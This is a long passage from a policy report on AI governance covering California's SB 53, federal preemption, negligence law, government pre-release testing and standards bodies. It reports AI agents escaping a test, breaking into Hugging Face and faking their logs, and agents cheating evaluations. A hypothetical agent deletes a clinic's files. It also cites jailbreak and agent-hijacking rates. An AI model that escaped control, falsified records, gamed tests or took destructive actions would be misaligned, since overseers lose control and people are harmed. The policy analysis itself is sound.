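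The incident-reporting duty had its first major test that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

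Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They thought the deception category might apply, but doubted that the break-in showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and they noted that outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer but leaves the question of catastrophic risk open. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it.

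### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. States that don't comply risk losing federal money for broadband, according to Government Technology. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and joined xAI's suit against Colorado, according to Enterprise DNA.

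An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or a court can, and GLACIS noted in June 2026 that neither had. Colorado's legislators repealed its Act by large majorities. In October 2025, before the order, the governor had formed a working group to revise it. Federal pressure may have hastened the repeal but doesn't fully explain it.

California and Texas have both planned for the possibility that federal law might override their AI rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In a statement filed with Texas's AI bill in June 2025, the governor instructed agencies to protect federal funding if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules.

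### Contracts and government purchasing

Government buyers can make guidance binding without a new statute. If an agency's contract for a chatbot requires the supplier to document its tests as the AI RMF describes, a supplier that doesn't has broken the contract and may lose the payment or the next order. The agency can also choose which of the framework's 72 outcomes it wants and add the numbers that NIST left out, such as a maximum error rate. These terms bind only the companies that sell to the agency.

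Federal contracts can also weaken state rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract for a secret military project forbade the developer to disclose incidents, it could override the requirement to report them to California within 15 days.

### Reasonable care in court

People hurt by an AI system may also sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. SB 53 does not affect these claims because it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Texas defence would not protect a company from negligence claims either, because it applies only when the attorney general sues under the Texas Act.

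American courts generally let both sides use industry standards and official guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a defendant who followed common practice can still lose. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had none, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless.

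Suppose a dialysis clinic's IT contractor asks an AI agent to clear out old files. The agent deletes the appointment system and its backups, and a patient misses treatment as a result, ends up in hospital and sues the developer. Assume the court accepts that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The figures and both developers are invented.

Alder, the developer in one version of the case, can show that it followed the AI RMF. Five months before release, its staff listed unwanted deletions as a risk. They ran 5,000 trial tasks, and the agent deleted something it shouldn't have in six of them. Alder then made the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, and an executive signed a memo accepting the remaining risk. The contractor had switched the confirmation off, so Alder's lawyers can argue that the company found the danger and took a sensible precaution against it.

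The patient's lawyers can use the same file against Alder, because it proves that the company knew its agent made this mistake about once in 800 tasks and still let customers turn off the safeguard. The AI RMF sets no acceptable rate of unwanted deletions, so the jury has to decide whether Alder was careful enough.

In the other version, the developer is Birch, whose engineers remember trying the agent on a few tasks but kept no records. An expert witness can tell the jury that free federal guidance had recommended testing and documentation since 2023, and Birch has to explain why it did neither. Birch does not automatically lose, because the guidance was voluntary and the patient must still prove that better precautions would have prevented the deletion. But Birch has a much weaker defense than Alder and would probably pay more to settle.

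### Whether safe harbours reward paperwork

Critics of safe harbours argue that they protect companies for producing documents, whether or not the documents make anyone safer. The Reason Foundation raises a similar concern about SB 53 in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The law makes large developers file regular risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and the think tank warns that the filings could bury the real risks unless the state analyses them. The AI RMF is especially open to this objection, because a company can claim substantial compliance without meeting any pass mark.

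Defenders can reply that companies otherwise have little legal reason to adopt voluntary guidance. SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* quotes a practitioner who advised security teams to list their AI uses, align with the AI RMF and be ready to show regulators their "due diligence". Such advice suggests that even a narrow law can prompt a company to consider the framework. It isn't evidence that the company's systems then fail less often, which nobody can yet measure because there have been so few cases under these laws.

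The reply is stronger for some designs than for others. Texas at least requires the company to have found its own violation, which rewards looking for problems as well as documenting them. A weakness of SB 53 is that it punishes developers for breaking their promises, so a vague plan carries less legal risk than a precise one.

Outside checks would make it harder for developers to pass off empty paperwork as safety work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual third-party audits. Under SB 53, developers need only describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) supports the law's approach of trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the government verifies their claims, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity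 to evaluate models.

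## Government testing of models before release

Britain and the United States have national testing teams of the kind California would need to check developers' claims for itself. UK AISI and CAISI (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026) can examine models before release because developers have agreed to let them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a second American process, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need early attention. None of these arrangements lets the testers stop a release.

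### From agreement to report

Testers and developers usually start with a memorandum of understanding. According to slides that NIST presented in March 2026, CAISI's memoranda give it access to models before and after release, let it share results with developers confidentially, and waive the developers' terms of service. CAISI needs the waiver because those terms normally forbid customers from attacking a model's safeguards, and a tester who did so from an ordinary account could lose access.

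The developer gives the testers access to the model, normally over the internet so that the weights stay on the company's servers. Testers often want one version with the safeguards that customers will get and another with some or all of them switched off, because they can learn little about what a model knows about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it. Training may still be under way, in which case they test a near-final version.

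To measure dangerous abilities, testers set the model tasks and grade the results. Hacking is fairly easy to grade. The testers hide a string of text in a practice computer system, and the model passes if it breaks in and finds the string. Biology is harder because it would be dangerous to test a recipe for a pathogen by making it, so testers compare the model's answers with those of experts or run uplift studies. They also give the model useful tools and several attempts. Even then, a failure shows only that these testers did not get the model to succeed in the time they had.

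AI agents can also pass evaluations by cheating. CAISI has published research on how they do this, for instance by looking up a published solution. Testers who don't read the logs may credit such an agent with a skill it lacks.

In safeguard tests, specialists assume that the model could do harm and test how hard it is to get answers that it should refuse. They look above all for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The number of hours they need to find one is a rough measure of the safeguards' strength.

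After testing a model, government testers send its developer a private report. The developer may fix the weaknesses and ask for another round of testing. Some results are made public in the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, and some on the testing institute's website. Testers who depend on the developer for access have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

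Testers who find something alarming can warn the developer and their own government. They cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing, hand over internal documents or fix a problem, and they cannot impose a fine or block the model's release. Their results also go out of date when the developer changes what the model can do, for example by giving it new tools a month after release.

### UK AISI

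UK AISI has no statutory basis. The British government set it up inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it relies on developers' promises for access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to testing before release, and the government has since signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also tests for abilities that could help a model escape its developer's control, such as copying itself to other computers. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can repeat much of its work.

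In December 2025, UK AISI published a trends report based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. By then, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

In UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also placed it in a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. They estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,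 Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded companies. It is more worrying for small firms that have no one monitoring their networks. A graded exercise like this also lets governments compare models that people outside the company have run under the same conditions, which a developer's own announcement cannot offer.

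### CAISI

The Commerce Department set up CAISI, which has no statute of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) counted five frontier developers with voluntary agreements by May 2026, after Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined.

CAISI also has agreements with outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, the data company Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University. The agreements give it data about how AI is spreading and private benchmarks, which developers are less likely to have trained their models on. For national security tests, it can call on other parts of government through TRAINS, a taskforce it chairs whose members include the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. This helps because a measurement agency has few weapons specialists of its own.

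NIST's slides divide CAISI's work into tests of general ability, national security tests, rapid evaluations of Chinese models and tests of agent security. CAISI's best-known published evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks.

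The security gap was much wider. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions they encountered during a task. These figures describe the models as they stood in 2025, under attacks that were already public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so the evaluation also served as an advertisement for American products. The figures may be sound, but a buyer in a third country would probably want another institute to repeat the tests.

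Testing a model only against publicly known attacks can make it look safer than it is. In January 2025 the centre's staff tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. After they designed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. CAISI has since automated the search for attacks, and NIST warns in its slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. A company whose model scores well on a fixed benchmark may therefore have learned little about how well it would resist such an attacker.

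CAISI's published comparisons focus on open-weight Chinese models. It shares most of its findings about unreleased American models confidentially with the developers. The centre's political independence is also in doubt, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now also answer informally to a White House office.

### Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order created a process separate from CAISI's agreements. The order, published in the Federal Register, gives federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

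The first was a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Agencies had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order mentions no other kind of danger here, so a model that was very good at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreement.

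The second task was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also choose those partners together with the government, to protect critical infrastructure such as power companies and banks.

The 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to everyone in April. Government testers could start on 30 January. The banks would have March to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals could use the same model to look for them. This head start is useful even if the government's test finds nothing surprising.

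Section 3(c) of the order that Trump signed says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press reports that both the May draft and the final order explicitly ruled this out. The Next Web, however, described the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, which contradicts Tech Policy Press's account.

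The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the procedures it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window. Developers have practical reasons to take part. They may want government contracts, and a company that refused would struggle to defend that decision if its model were then used in a serious attack.

| | UK AISI | CAISI agreements | EO 14409 process |
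|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Government policy and memoranda | Government policy and memoranda | Executive order and an unpublished framework |
| Main dangers tested | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; loss of control | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; hijacked agents | Cyber |
| Early access | By agreement | By agreement | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Published results | Some | Some, mainly on Chinese models | None known |
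| Can block a release | No | No | No |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role because the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would add a step to a process that has only 30 days, which the paper considers manageable.

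The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The order contains none, so a water company that wants early access cannot tell whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant has no criteria to cite in challenging the decision.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies apparently met their 1 August deadline. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the text or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

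On 4 August several technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called the current draft. That wording suggests the document could still change, even though it had been described as "complete". Forlini also reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, and it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asked the court to move quickly because, it said, new models were already going through the review. The first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, almost all blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved.

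The group then narrowed its request, and the government agreed in September to deal with it. On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, a decision that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported as coming despite that agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the index of withheld records, which has 30 entries covering 60 pages:

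- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The framework does not appear to have been published as of early December, but the index shows that the process is in use. The messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners more than five weeks before the framework was finished.

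The government has stronger reasons for keeping some of these records secret than others. Test questions have to stay secret, or developers could train models to pass the tests and foreign hackers could learn what the NSA worries about. The government says it drew the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and protecting such lists is a recognisable commercial interest. Secrecy is harder to justify for the terms on which a company takes part. The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, although the executive order calls for classified benchmarks and does not describe the framework as classified.

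Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no legal authority. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any such power, but readers cannot check whether officials respect that limit because the seven pages describing their procedure are secret. A secret framework also gives a rival, a state regulator or a foreign government nothing to copy.

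### Washington and the British testers

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI before American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. An official explained the request more bluntly, saying "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

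Neither company had a legal duty to comply, but UK AISI still lost access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. Neither the memoranda with the British government nor CAISI's agreement with UK AISI prevented this.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had withdrawn its recent request that American developers not share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may again share models without offending Washington, but they can still refuse to, and the White House could repeat its request. Britain has one of the most capable testing bodies in the world, yet a foreign government interrupted its supply of models with an informal request.

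Smaller countries depend even more on goodwill, and cooperation lets them share the work. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members have run three joint exercises. The first was a trial on one of Meta's open-weight models. In the second, testers worked in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in 2025, tested agents for risks including leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cyberattacks. The exercises mostly improve testing methods, for example by showing where an automated grader misjudges an answer in Swahili or Korean. The network gives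 its members no right to see unreleased models.

### Findings that led to fixes

Testers without legal power can still change a product. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who also hijacked the agent could have used the flaws to take control of the user's session, and CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

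UK AISI examined the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering changes, enforcing its policies more strictly and further training the filters that screen conversations. Anthropic also reported that month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, to address the whole class of weakness.

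The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an incentive to look cooperative. Still, they admitted to specific flaws that they had missed and outsiders had found, which is unusual in corporate announcements. UK AISI's own measurements also suggest that testing improved safeguards. Its specialists needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Developers were also improving their safeguards for other reasons, so testing can explain only part of the increase. The testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

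Fixing the security flaws that government testers found cost developers little compared with a late launch. A security team can patch a flaw in a day, and the developer is glad to have it gone. A finding that a model is too capable for its safeguards might cost the developer months of revenue, and the testers have much less to offer in exchange. No public case appears to show a government test result delaying a frontier model's release, though one might have happened without outsiders knowing, since the reports are private.

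Developers have also released models without waiting for a test. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave UK AISI access only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promises on safety. UK AISI had no power to penalize Google, and the model remained available.

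## Consensus standards: ISO, CEN-CENELEC and China's standards committee

Standards committees write down what every company in a field should do, and leave auditors, customers or regulators to check whether a particular company does it. The committees therefore don't need access to anyone's model. One document can affect thousands of companies, if the committee's members can agree on the text.

### From proposal to publication

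ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as DIN in Germany, BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, known as SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. A new standard normally goes through these steps:

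1. A national body proposes it. The committee's member countries vote on whether to start, and several of them must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes the first drafts. Their employers usually pay for their time.
3. Each national body gathers comments at home and sends them to the working group, which goes through them one by one.
4. The countries vote on a complete draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
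5. If the group then makes technical changes, the countries vote again, and this time they can only accept or reject the text.

Each country has one vote at ISO, so a company's size gives it no direct advantage in a ballot. But a large company can send experts to the national committees of several countries where it has offices, and try to persuade each committee.

CEN and CENELEC work similarly but give larger countries' votes more weight. They call the public comment round the "enquiry" and the last ballot the "formal vote". Their standard on quality management for AI, EN 18286, went through both. DIN (2026) published the draft in German and English in February and took comments until 20 April. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

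Standards bodies charge for most standards. DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286, and the final version also costs money. The price is negligible for a bank, but it adds up for a researcher or charity that wants to compare a dozen standards. Sales help fund the standards bodies, which is one reason they protect their copyright.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so it sets rules for how an organisation is run, but none for what its products must do. A company that follows it has to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, train its staff, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex adds 38 controls, such as recording where training data came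 from and giving employees a way to report concerns. The company may leave controls out if it explains why in a statement of applicability.

Any company can say that it follows the standard, but to get a certificate it must pass a two-stage audit by an outside firm. Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose agent deleted a dialysis clinic's appointment system, applies for one. In the first stage, the auditors read Alder's policies and risk assessments to see whether it is ready for the second. Some weeks later, they come back to interview staff and sample the records. They might pick three of the past year's twenty model updates and ask for the risk assessment behind each. If one is missing, they record a "nonconformity", which Alder has to correct. Once issued, the certificate lasts three years, and the auditors make a shorter visit every year.

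The auditors would check that Alder tested the agent for unwanted deletions, recorded how often they happened and had an executive with the proper authority accept the risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of unwanted deletions, so if Alder had kept to its own criteria, an auditor who thought its rate reckless would have little basis for refusing the certificate. The auditors don't have to run the agent. If Alder replaces the underlying model a month later, the certificate remains valid.

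Frontier developers have obtained these certificates, including Anthropic, which announced its own in January 2025. A customer can infer from the certificate that Anthropic had a working system for managing AI risk, but could not have learned from it about the hacking abilities that UK AISI measured in Claude Mythos Preview fifteen months later.

The certificate still has some value to buyers such as hospitals, which cannot inspect a software supplier's engineering department. A supplier that cannot find its own test results probably has more serious problems as well. The certificate's value depends on the auditors, whom the company chooses and pays. In 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for audit firms, and national accreditation bodies check those firms. Nobody seems to have tested whether certified companies' AI systems cause less harm than other companies'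 systems.

### The European route to legal effect

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, a European harmonised standard has legal force of its own, under an arrangement that predates the AI Act. Since 1985 the EU has put only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

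The Commission begins by sending the standards organisations a formal request. It sent the AI request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in June 2021, is responsible for the work. The requested standards cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The request does not cover general-purpose models, which have a code of practice instead of standards.

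Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or draft. The Commission assesses each finished standard against a checklist, which requires, for instance, that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices and that others be able to reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

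The European Commission considered citing an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This could have saved time, but the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses a thousand applicants has harmed them even if the refusals don't threaten its own objectives.

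ISO/IEC 42001 also had gaps. In a comparison for a July webinar, BSI (2026) found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents, communicating with the authorities or planning for the Act's conformity assessment. BSI did find controls on data management, but companies could choose whether to apply them.

JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard supporting the Act. The standard's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows the standard can now claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management. To claim it for its data or cybersecurity, the provider would need other standards, which are not ready.

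### Late drafts and the AI Omnibus

The table combines information from the Luxembourg list of July 2026, the cover of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026; citation in effect since October |
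| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out for enquiry, May 2026; publication listed for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development, July 2026 |
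| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The logging draft was due to go out for enquiry in February 2025 but went out more than fifteen months late, partly because large committees take longer to agree. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, called JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. He also pointed out that the Commission had asked for standards in areas where no state of the art existed. Committees take much longer to invent practices than to write down what competent engineers already do.

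When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it also found faults in how detailed the technical requirements were and in how the standards fitted together.

By October 2025 the delay was serious enough for CEN and CENELEC to change their procedure, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard with a positive result at the enquiry could skip the formal vote. A standard that skips the vote would be published without the changes requested in the enquiry, because JTC 21 would address those comments only in the next version. The wider working groups still see each draft for final comments, but commenting at the end gives them less influence over the text than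 writing it would.

The EU then postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to allow for the late standards. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before most of those rules were due to apply. Its second recital mentions "the delayed preparation of standards". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

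If a European bank uses a loan assistant like the one described earlier, its applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections on data quality and human oversight, although the bank still has to obey existing law on discrimination and data protection. These protections could have applied without the standards, because a company may show by other means that it complies. But companies would have had to guess what the authorities would accept, and a wrong guess would hurt the smaller ones most.

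The known reasons for the delay are innocent, but a company that dislikes a rule can now gain from slow work on the matching standard, and some of those companies send experts to the committee. A legislature that relies on consensus standards could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what applies if the standards are late.

### China's TC260

China's committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, answers to the state. The government's Standardization Administration set it up, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides its work. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei help draft its standards, and outsiders can comment on the drafts, but neither group can delay a standard that the regulator wants.

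TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework lists risks and suggests measures against them, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The committee also writes mandatory national standards, prefixed "GB", and recommended ones, prefixed "GB/T". A GB standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, together with government rules that require the labels.

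Even the recommended standards can be hard to avoid. In February 2024 TC260 issued basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a GB/T version followed in November 2025. Companies generally have to register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, and officials use these requirements to judge the application.

Unlike NIST's AI RMF, the 2024 document sets numerical thresholds. A company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last limit is sensible because without it a company could pass with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

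A state can set such figures quickly because it doesn't need everyone's consent. It can also decide what counts as unacceptable. The first category of risk in TC260's list is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to overthrow the political system, so a chatbot that discussed Chinese politics freely would fail. The thresholds apply mainly to what a chatbot says, so they are of little use for judging whether a model could break into a hospital's network. Other countries could set pass marks for a different list of risks.

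### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate JTC 21. In January 2025 it reported that, by its own count, 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

The standards bodies reply that the committee has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small firms, academics and charities. The European Commission cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

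The two majorities seem to contradict each other. The counts may cover different people, since the questionnaire concerned the working groups and the membership changes over time. They could also classify the same person differently. A self-employed consultant with a technology company as a client could appear as a consultancy in one count and as an independent in the other. Outsiders cannot resolve this because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics either. The platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

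A headcount would be a poor measure of influence anyway, because drafting takes years of meetings, and a company that pays an engineer to attend all of them will probably shape more of the text than a charity whose volunteer comes to a few. The EU tries to offset this by giving a combined average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. That work covers standards of every kind, and AI is a small part of it.

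Some of these organisations have substantial roles in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions' confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition mostly observes. These groups are better represented than critics sometimes suggest, though the Commission concedes that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

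Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and much of the technical knowledge they have. Although that is a good argument against banning industry experts, it is a weak one against naming their employers. The Commission says only that somebody would have to assess how naming employers would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

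The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law, but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission does review the substance of the standards, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

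### Engineers and rights

European product standards traditionally cover matters such as how hot a toaster's casing may get. The AI Act also uses them for fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes this as a first for harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label that lets a product circulate in the European market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) notes that the EU system was meant to keep political decisions with the EU's institutions and leave only "purely technical" ones to the standards organisations.

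The loan assistant shows how hard that is. Its approval rates for two ethnic groups differed by seven points, but its rates of wrongful refusal differed by only one. If a standard on bias required banks to use the second measure, the committee would have decided for all of Europe that the seven-point gap was acceptable. If it required banks only to choose a measure and document the choice, the committee would have left that political question to each bank. Better technical knowledge would not resolve this dilemma, because the disagreement is about what fairness requires.

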